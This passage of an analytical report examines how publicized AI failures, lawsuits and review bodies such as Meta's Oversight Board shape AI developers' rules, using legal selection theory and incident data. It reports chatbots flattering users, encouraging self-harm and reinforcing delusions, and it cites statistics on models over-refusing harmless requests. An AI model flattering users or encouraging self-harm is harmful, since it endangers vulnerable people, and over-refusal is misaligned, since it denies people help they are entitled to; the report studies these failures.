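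OpenAI tested its models against the new rules with prompts covering typical and complicated situations. Other AI models wrote some of the prompts, and expert reviewers checked the full set. The models followed the rules considerably better than OpenAI's best system of the previous May, and OpenAI attributed most of the improvement to better training rather than to changes in the rules. Testing typical situations also lets a developer see what a rule does when nothing has gone wrong, which learning from incidents does not.

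This revision made the rules more permissive, while the revisions on teenagers and the police made them stricter. Schauer and Zeckhauser would expect something like this, because people tend to blame a decision-maker more for harm it caused than for good it failed to do. But a few revisions cannot establish a pattern, and the Gemini case does not fit this one well, since Google's critics objected to the tool's attempt at caution.

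The contrast is imperfect. The people who comment on a specification are a small and unusual group. OpenAI also planned to add problems found in real use to its test prompts. The company may also have had particular incidents in mind without mentioning them, just as its December 2025 announcement left out the lawsuits.

In its March 2026 account of how it revises the Spec, OpenAI listed public failures among several ordinary reasons for a change. It said that when training produces behavior that contradicts the Spec, it treats this as a serious bug and corrects either the model or the Spec, so someone has to decide which was wrong. After the sycophancy incident, it corrected the model. OpenAI says it wants to keep revising the Spec without making it "an unstable moving target", and it has published tests that compare its models' behavior with the Spec section by section. Anthropic also says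 it expects to keep revising Claude's constitution and that it asks Claude models for feedback on the text.

These descriptions come from the companies that run the process. They make it credible that incidents are only one source of change, but do not show how much influence an incident has once it reaches the people who write the rules.

### Timing, cause and selection

Of the four incidents, only the one involving teenagers led to an announced change in a published specification. The others led to changes in a product, a release process or the instructions for a company's staff.

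| Revision | Earlier rule | What changed, and when | Evidence besides the incident | New errors or reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini images of people, 2024 | Training to show a range of people | Google paused all images of people within about three weeks of launch | Google's review of its training; no published error rates | The pause also stopped harmless images; Google lifted it after about six months, with limits |
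| GPT-4o sycophancy, 2025 | The Model Spec already discouraged flattery | OpenAI changed the system prompt within three days, restored the old model, then changed its tests and release rules | Favorable tests and user ratings; doubts among expert testers | OpenAI reversed the update and kept the rule; no count of launches wrongly delayed |
| Users under 18, 2025 | One ideal behavior at first, with some later protections for known minors | New teen rules within three weeks of the first lawsuit, and in the Model Spec within four months | Physicians' advice and measurements of bad responses | Some harmless requests refused and some adults misclassified, by design; OpenAI later extended the rules |
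| Reports to the police, 2026 | Report only credible and imminent planning | More flexible criteria, apparently before the shooting; further commitments within a week of the news | Advice from mental health, behavioral and police experts | No published count of people wrongly reported; no reversal |
| Contrast: Model Spec, February 2025 | First version, May 2024 | More emphasis on intellectual freedom, after nine months | Comments, research, pilot studies and test prompts | OpenAI reported better compliance, but did not measure errors caused by the new rules |

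The sycophancy case has the clearest link between an incident and a revision. OpenAI investigated that release, found gaps in its testing, and adopted changes to address them. The police case shows the risk of relying on dates, because anyone who knew only when OpenAI announced the looser criteria would wrongly have placed them after the shooting.

A revision can also follow an incident by coincidence. If a developer revised its rules on 30 of 100 topics every year for reasons unrelated to the news, and 20 of the 100 topics happened to have a public incident beforehand, about six topics would have an incident followed by a revision. A reporter could convincingly but wrongly describe each of those six revisions as a response to the incident.

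The way people find these cases makes this problem worse. They look for a public failure and then for a change that the developer announced, so they miss incidents after which nothing changed and most of the changes that developers made quietly. This search also favors companies that explain themselves. Three of the four incidents here involve OpenAI, which publishes its rules and often writes about its mistakes, so the count is weak evidence of whether OpenAI reacts to incidents more than its competitors do. Schauer and Zeckhauser concede that their examples have the same weakness.

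A better test would start with a list of topics instead of a list of scandals. In the imaginary example, a researcher would compare the share of revised rules among the 20 topics that had an incident with the share among the other 80. A higher share among the 20 would not show that incidents caused the revisions, because dangerous topics probably produce more incidents and also get more attention from rule writers. The researcher would need to compare topics that seemed equally dangerous beforehand, only some of which later made the news.

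## Data on which AI failures become public

To find out whether incidents cause developers to change their rules, researchers would need a list of AI failures that includes unpublicized ones, and no such list exists. The largest public collections of AI incidents come mainly from news reports, so they consist of failures that somebody thought worth publicizing.

### From a failure to a database entry

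The AI Incident Database relies on people who send in articles. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions, mostly news articles, and that 123 named contributors had supplied 84 percent of them. Human editors had sorted the submissions into 1,460 incidents. Most contributors apparently read about an incident and then submit the article.

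The OECD, an international organization of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to monitor AI incidents. The software groups news articles about the same event, and an AI model classifies the event as an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly have led to an incident) or neither. The monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It looks for related articles in four-day windows, so a follow-up story weeks later can be listed as a second incident.

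Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between an AI failure and an entry in an incident database. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognize that AI caused it, and a record of it has to survive. That record must then reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. Differences at each step compound. In a hypothetical example, a failure with a 90 percent chance of passing each step has a 53 percent chance of passing all six, while one with a 50 percent chance at each step has less than a 2 percent chance.

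A shocking answer from an American chatbot is likely to become a public incident, especially if it spreads on social media and the company responds. A credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language may never become one if nobody affected can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model.

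The AI Incident Database probably excludes most over-refusals, because it defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. A chatbot's refusal to help with a harmless short story would seldom qualify, even if the user reported it.

Other researchers who work with these records give similar warnings. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the media favor surprising or controversial events, and that contributors submit only a very small fraction of the incidents the media report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, says that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, are likely to be missing because they seldom produce a single event to report. It contains no child's own account. The largest block of records in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which covers failures of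 AI agents, came from one research website. People seldom report a safeguard that worked. Most of these warnings rest on reasoning rather than measurement, because measuring a gap requires some knowledge of what is missing.

Government reporting rules add little to the public data on AI failures. The European Union requires some AI providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. California's law covers only a few leading developers and the most serious incidents, and a similar New York law takes effect in 2027. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with an AI-specific reporting requirement as of May 2026.

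Companies rarely report incidents to their investors either. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risk disclosures that companies must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies had reported 33 of the incidents (1.7 percent) in their filings. They had mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation. However, companies have to disclose only what matters to investors, and they may discuss a failure elsewhere, as OpenAI did after the sycophancy incident. The study also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet, Google's parent.

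### What people use AI assistants for

To judge how unusual the public failures are, we need to know what people ordinarily do with AI. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* introduces a 2025 study by the company's economists and David Deming of Harvard. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the results, the researchers randomly sampled 1.58 million messages. Practical guidance made up 28.3 percent, writing 28.1 percent and seeking information 21.3 percent. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* reported that only 1.9 percent concerned relationships or personal reflection.

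*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) cites a nationally representative American survey in which about 25 percent of users had turned to AI for emotional support. That could be consistent with such conversations making up only 1.9 percent of all messages. If everyone sent the same number of messages, and a quarter of users sought emotional support in one of every 13 they sent, the total share would be 1.9 percent.

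*Brainrot* (2026) describes a third figure, which is harder to reconcile with the others. In a survey by Zao-Sanders, drawn mainly from anonymous Reddit posts, personal support made up 31 percent of use. That category is broader, since it includes organizing one's life. Some of the difference is probably also a selection effect, because people are more likely to post about a chatbot that gave them a sense of purpose than about one that tidied a paragraph.

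OpenAI has since published regular updates, including the ages of people who sent messages on each topic in September 2026. Its categories are broad by design. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, points out that "seeking information" covers both interpreting symptoms and looking up celebrity trivia. A message's topic also doesn't show whether the model answered it well or refused to answer.

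Developers have better information about the conversations that lead to the worst headlines. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of sign:

| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15 percent (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05 percent (explicit or implicit signs) |
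| Psychosis or mania | 0.07 percent | 0.01 percent |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15 percent | 0.03 percent |

By these figures, messages asking for help with writing outnumber those with signs of suicidal thinking by more than 500 to one. But ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users by December 2025, and 0.15 percent of them is about 1.3 million people every week. Such conversations are a tiny part of what the rules govern, yet far too common for a developer to treat as anomalies.

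Rare events are also difficult to count. Suppose that 500 messages in a million show suicidal thinking, and that a detector finds 90 percent of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. It will flag 450 messages correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases. Even clinicians agreed on whether a response was good only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

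### Self-harm in the records and in estimates

Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figures to estimate how many conversations in the United States involved a chatbot that encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They then compared public records with this estimate.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million |
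| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share of those conversations with a bad response | 60 percent | 33 percent |

The estimates suggest that a typical chatbot conversation became safer while the number of conversations tripled, although someone who saw only the database would think that chatbots had become much more dangerous. A developer should probably change its rules if they are failing more often, but it may need to do something else if better rules are reaching more people.

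The estimate of 4 million is probably much too high. Mengesha and colleagues took the share of bad responses from OpenAI's tests on challenging conversations, which OpenAI selects because its models are likely to fail on them. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Like close court cases, these conversations are a selected sample. But even if the true number were 1 percent of the estimate, there would have been 40,000 bad responses in 2025, compared with 12 entries in the database.

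Only six of the 12 entries described individual people, and the others were safety tests or stories about a wider pattern. The OECD's monitor produced 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories. Changes in press attention could explain part of the increase between the two years. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) predicts that attention to AI will raise the number of reports at first, and that familiarity will lower it later as similar failures stop being news.

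### Complaints about refusals

Reddit is a source of cases that does not depend on journalists. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to find about 575,000 Reddit posts about harm from AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026. The model assigned 24,513 posts to a category for filters and moderation that wrongly block safe material, more than four times the 5,393 it assigned to a category for severe mental health crises and self-harm.

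The first category includes social media platforms wrongly removing users' posts, as well as over-refusal. In a test, about 30 percent of the posts the model selected were not really about AI harm. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and over 70 percent of the posts described harm to the writer. Someone whose story a chatbot refused to continue may complain right away, while someone in a severe crisis may never post about it. Reddit therefore probably overstates how common refusals are relative to crises, and news reports probably understate it.

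We can't tell from test scores how often AI models refuse harmless requests in real conversations. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), 72 models refused an average of 11.9 percent of harmless instructions. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found more over-refusal on 200 safe prompts that deliberately contained sensitive words than on 1,000 ordinary safe requests from real users. The rate depends heavily on which requests researchers include, and neither study counts over-refusals in a random sample of real conversations.

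### A worked example with invented figures

Publicity could distort a developer's view of a model's errors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model makes 1,000 errors in a month, 100 of them harmful answers and 900 over-refusals. If one in ten harmful answers and one in a thousand over-refusals become public, a developer who relies on public incidents would see about ten harmful answers and one over-refusal.

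| | Harmful answers | Over-refusals | Harmful answers as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 100 | 900 | 10 percent |
| Chance of becoming public | 10 percent | 0.1 percent | |
| Expected public errors | 10 | 0.9 | 92 percent |

Harmful answers are a tenth of the errors but about 92 percent of those that become public. In about two months out of five, no over-refusals would become public. A developer who knew what share of each type of error becomes public could correct for the difference by dividing each public total by that share. But nobody knows the real shares, and in a month with no public over-refusals there is nothing to divide.

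Harmful answers may still deserve most of the developer's attention, because they can do far more damage than over-refusals. If one harmful answer does as much damage as nine over-refusals, the two kinds of error do equal damage in total. If it does as much as 100, harmful answers cause 92 percent of the damage, which is also their share of public errors because they are 100 times as likely to become public. Above that ratio, news coverage understates their share of the damage. Encouraging a suicide surely does more damage than 100 refusals to write a limerick, but a rude joke probably does less than 100 refusals to explain the side effects of a medicine.

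A developer who weights public errors by severity mistakenly counts severity twice, because severity already helped determine which errors became public. If a harmful answer is ten times as bad as an over-refusal, harmful answers cause 53 percent of the total damage. A developer who applies the same factor of ten to the public errors will put that share at 99 percent.

The question for a proposed rule is narrower: how many errors of each kind would it add or remove? A stricter rule that prevented 50 of the 100 harmful answers but caused 600 more over-refusals would be worth adopting if a harmful answer were more than 12 times as bad as an over-refusal. In the public record, however, the rule would seem to prevent about eight errors for every one it caused, so it would look worth adopting even if the two kinds of error were equally bad.

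### Testing the conditions of the Priest-Klein model

In this example, severe errors are more likely to become public. Priest and Klein's model predicts that bargaining makes close disputes more likely to reach trial, but each of the model's conditions fits public incidents poorly.

The model assumes two parties who both have a good idea of what happened and who estimate the same thing, but one person can make an AI failure public by posting a screenshot. The developer may not know that the conversation took place until it appears in the news, and the user may not know that the answer was wrong. Some incidents have no user to act as the second party. If AI-written articles gradually make a search engine less useful, for example, the harm is spread among millions of people who have no particular dispute with the developer.

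Public AI failures also usually involve no bargaining. Most users who post a strange answer never ask the developer for anything first, and a newspaper that has the story is not supposed to accept money to drop it. So publicity, unlike a trial in the model, does not imply that the two sides disagreed about who was right.

In the traffic example, the cost of a trial creates the 20-point threshold that filters out clear cases. If the threshold were zero, the plaintiff would be the more optimistic side half of the time at every speed, so half of all disputes would go to trial whether they were close or not.

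Posting a screenshot takes almost no effort and may bring attention or sympathy. If people gained more from going public than from staying quiet, the threshold would be negative and the model's prediction would reverse. With a threshold of minus 20 points, disputes exactly on the 30 mph line would go ahead 68 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent at 40 mph and 99 percent at 45. This is only an illustration, since the formula assumes bargaining. It also predicts trials over obviously careful drivers, whereas journalists seldom write about a chatbot that did nothing wrong. But it shows that close cases are more likely to go to trial because of the expense of a trial, and that this pattern is not a general feature of disputes.

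In the model, unequal stakes matter only because they affect which cases settle. A developer may have far more at stake than a user who posts a screenshot, but that does not keep the developer's worst failures quiet if it has no chance to settle. The user's stake probably matters more, since a bereaved family has far more reason to speak out than someone who had to rephrase a question.

Finally, the parties in the model are unsure which side of the line a case is on, whereas many public AI failures leave little doubt. The flattery that embarrassed OpenAI broke rules the company had already written, and few people would defend a chatbot that encourages a teenager to kill himself. A clear failure makes a better story because readers can see what went wrong without studying the developer's policy. But the developer learns less from it about where to put the line, since it would be a failure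 under almost any sensible rule.

The media's interest in controversy may instead draw attention to borderline cases. People argued over whether OpenAI should have reported the Tumbler Ridge account to the police because the right threshold for reporting was unclear. The idea that publicity favors clear failures is an inference from how news works, and no study described here has measured how far public incidents are from the line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior.

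### When an incident becomes a lawsuit

A lawsuit over an AI failure is both a legal dispute and a public incident. Once a family sues, both sides have lawyers, a trial is expensive, and either side can offer to settle. Filing the suit also makes news, so the developer and the public hear about the case however it ends. The case therefore remains among the incidents that influence AI rules even if a settlement keeps it out of the law reports.

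In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Google, which had rehired the company's founders, was also a defendant. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle. ABC 17 News reported that they had also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. After the agreement, the federal court in Florida dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). If the settlement becomes final, no court will decide whether the companies were legally responsible for the death.

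The companies may have settled because they expected to lose, or because they feared the publicity of a trial and a precedent that would help other families. Selection theory allows for any of these motives, and outsiders can't tell which applied without knowing the settlement terms. If AI companies behave like the malpractice insurers that Studdert and colleagues studied, they will settle many of the claims they deserve to lose, and courts will decide a disproportionate number of weak ones. Five settlements are too few to show whether this is happening.

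The disputes affected the product even though they ended in settlements. Character.AI restricted users under 18 in October 2025, while Garcia's suit was still pending. After the settlements, the company and the law center that represented the families said they would keep working together on young people's safety. Other developers can learn from the episode, but no court has told them what the law requires.

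On October 14, 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI in separate state courts. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists them as Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and will keep adding safeguards. Florida had sued in June, and dozens of private suits are pending.

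Unlike a family, a state can sue on behalf of people who would never sue for themselves, and it may care more about changing the product or winning publicly than about money. That could make a ruling more likely, but states settle too. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the suits came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

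Even a ruling might give little guidance on how a chatbot should behave. Phillips (2026) reported in *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* that the suits rest on consumer protection laws. A court could find that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety without deciding when the model should refuse a request. Eight courts could also reach different answers, as state courts did in cases about builders and faulty windows.

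Over-refusals are the AI failures least likely to produce a court ruling. In the traffic example, a trial costs the two sides $20,000 more than a settlement. Their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning can't differ by more than 100 percentage points, so in the model no claim worth less than $20,000 can go to trial. A person who wasted ten minutes on a refused question has lost perhaps a few dollars. Harms that build up slowly, or that nobody traces to an AI system, are also unlikely to reach a judge. If courts come to shape the rules for chatbots, they will do it mostly through cases about serious injury, where refusals will come up mainly because the plaintiff argues that the chatbot should have refused more often.

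### What carries over and what nobody has measured

Priest and Klein's broadest claim, that the cases a rule-maker sees differ systematically from the rest, very probably holds for public AI incidents. There are only 12 database entries, compared with many thousands of bad responses, so the entries could easily be unrepresentative, and both incident definitions and press coverage favor dramatic harm. The prediction that close cases dominate does not apply to publicity, because it depends on litigation costs and settlement bargaining, which publicity doesn't involve. There is also no reason to expect half of public complaints to be justified. These predictions could still hold for AI lawsuits, but courts have not yet decided enough of them to test this.

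Nobody has published the chance that each kind of error becomes public, so the worked example uses invented figures. A developer could estimate the relative chances by comparing a year's public incidents with the errors in a random sample of that year's conversations. If harmful answers made up 90 percent of the public errors and 10 percent of the sampled errors, and over-refusals made up the rest of both, a harmful answer would be 81 times as likely as an over-refusal to become public.

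Reviewers who did not know which errors had made the news could then score how far each one was from the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behavior in the developer's rules. If the public errors scored much farther from that boundary, this would support the argument that clear failures are more likely to make the news. The developer would also need to record which errors its rule writers discussed, since they may learn of many through internal monitoring that the public never sees.

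## Court safeguards against unrepresentative cases and their AI counterparts

Courts can't choose which disputes arise, just as developers can't choose which AI failures make the news. But courts have several ways to keep an unusual dispute from producing a bad rule, and each has at least a rough counterpart at AI companies or social media platforms.

### Choosing which appeals to hear

The US Supreme Court can refuse most appeals without explaining why. It fully decided 83 cases in its 2003 term and now decides fewer, though it also receives fewer. *The Statistics* (2025), the *Harvard Law Review*'s annual count, reports 58 full opinions for the term that began in October 2024. The Court agreed to hear 68 of the 4,021 petitions it considered, or 1.7 percent.

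This freedom lets the justices pass over a case with distracting facts and wait for a cleaner one that raises the same question. They can also dismiss a case after accepting it. In the 2024 term the Court dismissed three cases, including appeals by Facebook and Nvidia, because it decided it should not have taken them.

Choosing cases does not make them representative, however. The Court took 4.7 percent of the petitions from people and companies that paid the filing fee, but only 0.2 percent of those from people who could not afford it. Many in the second group have no lawyer, so weaker petitions may explain much of the gap, but the justices still learn little about that group's disputes. The Court also overturned about three-quarters of the decisions it reviewed in full. That makes sense for a court looking for mistakes to correct, but a justice who thought these cases were typical would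 conclude that lower courts are usually wrong.

The Court also cannot always take its time. Vladeck, in *182. Closing the Book on OT2024*, counts 140 rulings by the full Court on emergency applications, compared with 55 signed opinions in argued cases. In an emergency application, a party asks the justices to block or allow something while a lawsuit continues, and they usually decide without full written and oral argument.

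An AI developer has even more freedom than the Supreme Court, because it does not have to write a rule about any particular failure. But famous failures are the hardest for a company to pass over, and they often have the most distracting facts. OpenAI already chooses the worked examples in its Model Spec, but it has not published evidence that doing so leads to better rules.

### Waiting for more cases

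Schauer suggests that the Supreme Court could wait to take up a new question until several lower courts have decided it. The justices would then know whether the case they took was typical, and would have other examples in mind when they wrote the rule. A court that has to hear every appeal can also delay making a rule by deciding a case without an opinion, as federal appeals courts often do. Schauer warns that delay may not fully solve the problem, because judges may interpret every later case in light of the first.

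Waiting for more cases also protects against bad luck much better than against bias in which cases arrive. Suppose one dispute in ten involves some unusual fact. If disputes reached the court at random, the fact would appear in the first case 10 percent of the time, but in three or more of the first five less than 1 percent of the time. Now suppose disputes with this fact are ten times as likely as others to reach the court. They would make up 53 percent of the court's cases, and the chance of seeing three or more in the first five would be 55 percent. A court that waited for five cases could easily become more confident that the unusual fact was normal.

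For a developer, the counterpart is a temporary fix that limits the harm while staff look for similar conversations. Google stopped generating pictures of people for six months, and OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which gave both companies time to work on replacements. A developer can search its own records in days, whereas lower courts may take years to produce several decisions on the same question. The search could also find conversations that nobody complained about, while a court that waits cannot find disputes that nobody brought. Neither company has shown that the extra time improved its rules.

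### Narrow holdings, advisory opinions and equity

A narrow holding settles little more than the dispute before the court. In an extreme example, *Bush v. Gore*, which decided the 2000 presidential election, the Supreme Court wrote that its reasoning was "limited to the present circumstances". If a narrow holding is mistaken, the mistake affects fewer people, and later courts can extend the holding if it works well. But people whose situations are slightly different still don't know what the law requires.

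Courts face a similar choice when someone claims that a statute is unconstitutional. The judge can block the statute only as it applies to that person, or strike it down for everyone, which requires imagining all the other people it affects. Schauer argues that the case at hand distorts what judges imagine, which is a reason to prefer the narrower ruling.

OpenAI's rules for teenagers are narrow in this sense because they don't affect most adults. A developer can also add one worked example to its specification instead of a new principle. But narrow wording does not guarantee a narrow effect, because training can change how a model answers requests the rule doesn't mention. Google's image generator became far more cautious than the company intended. A developer can check for such side effects by testing the model on requests just outside the new rule and counting how many answers changed.

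An advisory opinion answers a legal question when there is no dispute to decide. American federal courts refuse to give them, but the constitutions of Massachusetts and Michigan let state officials request them, and constitutional courts in other countries commonly provide them. Sympathy has less influence on the judge because there are no litigants to help. If real disputes mislead judges as much as Schauer believes, federal courts have less reason to require one.

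The nearest counterpart at an AI company is a rule written before a product's release, when nobody has been hurt yet. OpenAI's February 2025 revision of the Model Spec also did not follow an announced incident, but the company did not measure whether the new rules caused fewer errors than the old ones.

Equity allows a court to help one party without changing the general rule. For example, a judge may excuse a shopkeeper who renewed a lease a few days late and would otherwise lose the business, while still enforcing deadlines for everyone else. This also protects other people, because the judge doesn't need to weaken the rule on deadlines. Likewise, the court in Shahshahani's model could keep its cutoff unchanged if it could order payment to just the one injured worker. The protection fails if later courts treat the exception as a precedent.

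Some of OpenAI's rules allow similar relief. Businesses can override many of the Model Spec's defaults, so a service for nurses could tell the model to discuss drug doses more frankly without OpenAI changing the default for everyone. But these overrides have to be arranged in advance, and a person with an unusual need in an ordinary chat has no judge to ask for an exception. A private settlement resembles equity more closely, since it can compensate a family without changing the rules. In practice, it may not relieve the pressure to change them. Character.AI, for example, had already restricted users under 18 before it settled with the families who sued.

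### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board after a series of scandals. The Board reviews Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up, mostly when users appeal. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on each post. The Board also recommends changes to Meta's general rules. Meta must respond to these recommendations publicly within 60 days but can decline them.

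The Oversight Board is a useful test of learning from selected cases because it does not try to take typical ones. It accepts only those it thinks will have the biggest lasting impact, according to an article excerpted by The Living Library. It also considers themes when choosing cases. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) explains that a focus on elections influenced which cases it took on voter fraud, misinformation and political satire.

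In 2024 the Board received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals. The appeals were also a selected group. A third came from the United States and Canada, and only 3 percent came from Sub-Saharan Africa, which has about three times as many people as those two countries combined.

One of the main criticisms of the Board is that it decides few cases. In the podcast discussion *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), Klonick, a legal scholar who studied the Board's creation from inside Meta, says she thinks this criticism is misguided because many of the disputed decisions are simple errors that Meta readily reverses. Yoshino, a member of the Board, agrees that many of the posts the Board rules on plainly broke Meta's rules, and thinks its recommendations have had more effect than its rulings.

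In one such post, a picture of a curtain and its caption together encouraged transgender people to kill themselves. Meta's rules already banned this, so the Board asked whether moderators had enough training to recognize coded attacks. A clear failure can therefore help identify problems with enforcement, even though it is little help in deciding exactly what the rule should ban.

Klonick's reply does not fully answer the objection, because a few chosen cases can't show how common each kind of error is. The Board could learn that from a random sample. If it reviewed 400 randomly chosen appeals, it could estimate, to within about five percentage points, the share that Meta had decided wrongly, but the estimate would not cover people who never appealed.

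A case from India suggests that the Board can sometimes find an unusual post that represents many others. Meta's rules banned a video of a sexual assault that someone had posted to raise awareness of such attacks. The Board recommended an exception for posts with this purpose, as long as they contained no nudity and met other conditions. Only staff who handle escalated cases can apply the exception, so it works somewhat like equity, although Meta wrote it into its rules. The video was clearly not an isolated case, since Meta identified more than 15,000 posts in three months that fit the new criteria, including some it would previously have removed. However, the Board doesn't say how many harmful posts the exception wrongly protected, so we can't tell whether the total number of mistakes fell.

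A 2026 decision is harder to judge. It concerned a Russian activist who tried to burn his passport at a press event and then tore it up. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists the case, in which the Board upheld Meta's decision but called for an exception to Meta's privacy rules. Whether the exception is a good idea depends on how often news posts show identity documents harmlessly and how often they expose someone to fraud, which a single case can't show.

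Meta can also ask the Oversight Board for a policy advisory opinion, which addresses a general issue instead of a particular post. It requested one on the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr". Meta had been removing posts that used the word for people it designated as dangerous, and this caused more removals than any other single word. The Board recommended allowing the word unless a post praised such people or showed signs of violence. After Meta changed the rule, the daily number of posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5 percent. The rule evidently affected a lot of speech, but the increase could partly reflect events in the news, and it does not measure how many of the additional posts were harmless.

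An advisory opinion avoids the influence of a single case, but Meta decides when to ask for one. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reports that Meta made major changes to its fact-checking and moderation rules without the Board's input. The groups said Meta had abandoned "any pretense of oversight". Meta's control over the questions is also a selection effect, because Meta can keep the most important rules away from the reviewers.

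Evidence on the Board's influence is mixed. By August 2025 it had made 317 recommendations, and it classed 74 percent as ones Meta had carried out, was working on or said it already followed. Published information confirmed that Meta had fully carried out 60 and partly carried out 47, about a third of the total. Yoshino and Lemos (2026) write in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that Meta has adopted roughly 75 percent in whole or in part, which is more generous than the 2025 breakdown. Some recommendations have had measurable effects. Writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) reports that the company improved its notices to users whose posts it restricts because a government says they break local law. Over a year, the share of these users who received a notice rose by 9 percent on Facebook and 16 percent on Instagram.

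These figures show that the Board can change Meta's rules and practices, but not that its chosen cases lead to better rules than a random sample would have.

A body that takes every eligible dispute removes one layer of selection. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 24,000 disputes over social media decisions in the European Union in a year, more than half of them eligible for review. The organization says its work is starting to reveal patterns of flawed enforcement. But its decisions don't bind the platforms, and people still have to decide to complain. Appeals Centre Europe also says that in most disputes over suspended accounts, the platforms don't supply the content it needs for an independent review.

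Several people have proposed similar bodies for AI. In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, Schuett discusses Meta's Board as an example AI companies could learn from. Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to have independent bodies that decide specific cases and publish their reasons, with funding the companies can't withdraw. They credit Anthropic with creating a trust whose appointees hold most seats on the company's board of directors, but object that the trust's governing agreement is secret. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel calls for outside oversight of Anthropic's rules for its models.

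All three of these critics of Anthropic belong to the Oversight Board, which has an interest in the idea. Carozza's *What We're Working on Next* (2026) announced that the Board would extend its work to AI and the wider technology industry. In October, the Board's *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026) addressed AI developers directly. Yoshino doubts that AI companies will create such a body before a major crisis. If he is right, its first cases may come from the kind of event most likely to distort a rule.

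### Case-based alignment

Researchers can build a collection of cases instead of waiting for them to arrive. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed guiding AI models with a set of judged examples alongside written rules, and demonstrated the early steps on requests for legal advice.

The researchers began with 33 questions, many of them from a Reddit forum on legal problems. In one, the owner of a free mobile game that sells its users' data asks what the company's legal strategy should be. Twenty legal experts then met in six small online workshops to discuss which of five kinds of answer an AI should give, ranging from a warning or a refusal to specific legal facts. They also named the facts that affected their choice, such as whether children played the game and what data the company collected.

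Next, the researchers had GPT-4 write new versions of a question by changing one of these facts. In three versions of the game question, the advertisers collect no data, collect it separately, or collect it and share it with the company. In the last step, members of the public rate how appropriate each answer is and how likely it is to harm them or someone else who asks the same thing. They can also correct details that make no sense. The finished collection would supply precedents for new questions.

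Varying the facts addresses one of Schauer's concerns, that a vivid case misleads a rule-maker about which facts matter. If people give the same rating whether or not the advertisers share data, that fact probably doesn't belong in the rule. After a public incident such as a teenager's suicide, a developer could likewise vary the user's age, whether the user is writing fiction, and whether there are signs of distress, then ask people when the model should refuse.

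But varying the questions does not make the collection representative. If researchers made three versions of each of the 33 questions for each of five facts, they would have 495 new cases, but a legal problem missing from the original questions would probably still be missing. The original questions were also unusual by design, because Feng and colleagues looked for questions on which people's values might conflict. They suggest that ambiguous cases, and cases on which people have no firm view, may make poor precedents. Leaving these out would tilt the collection toward clear cases, the opposite of trials, which bargaining tilts toward close cases.

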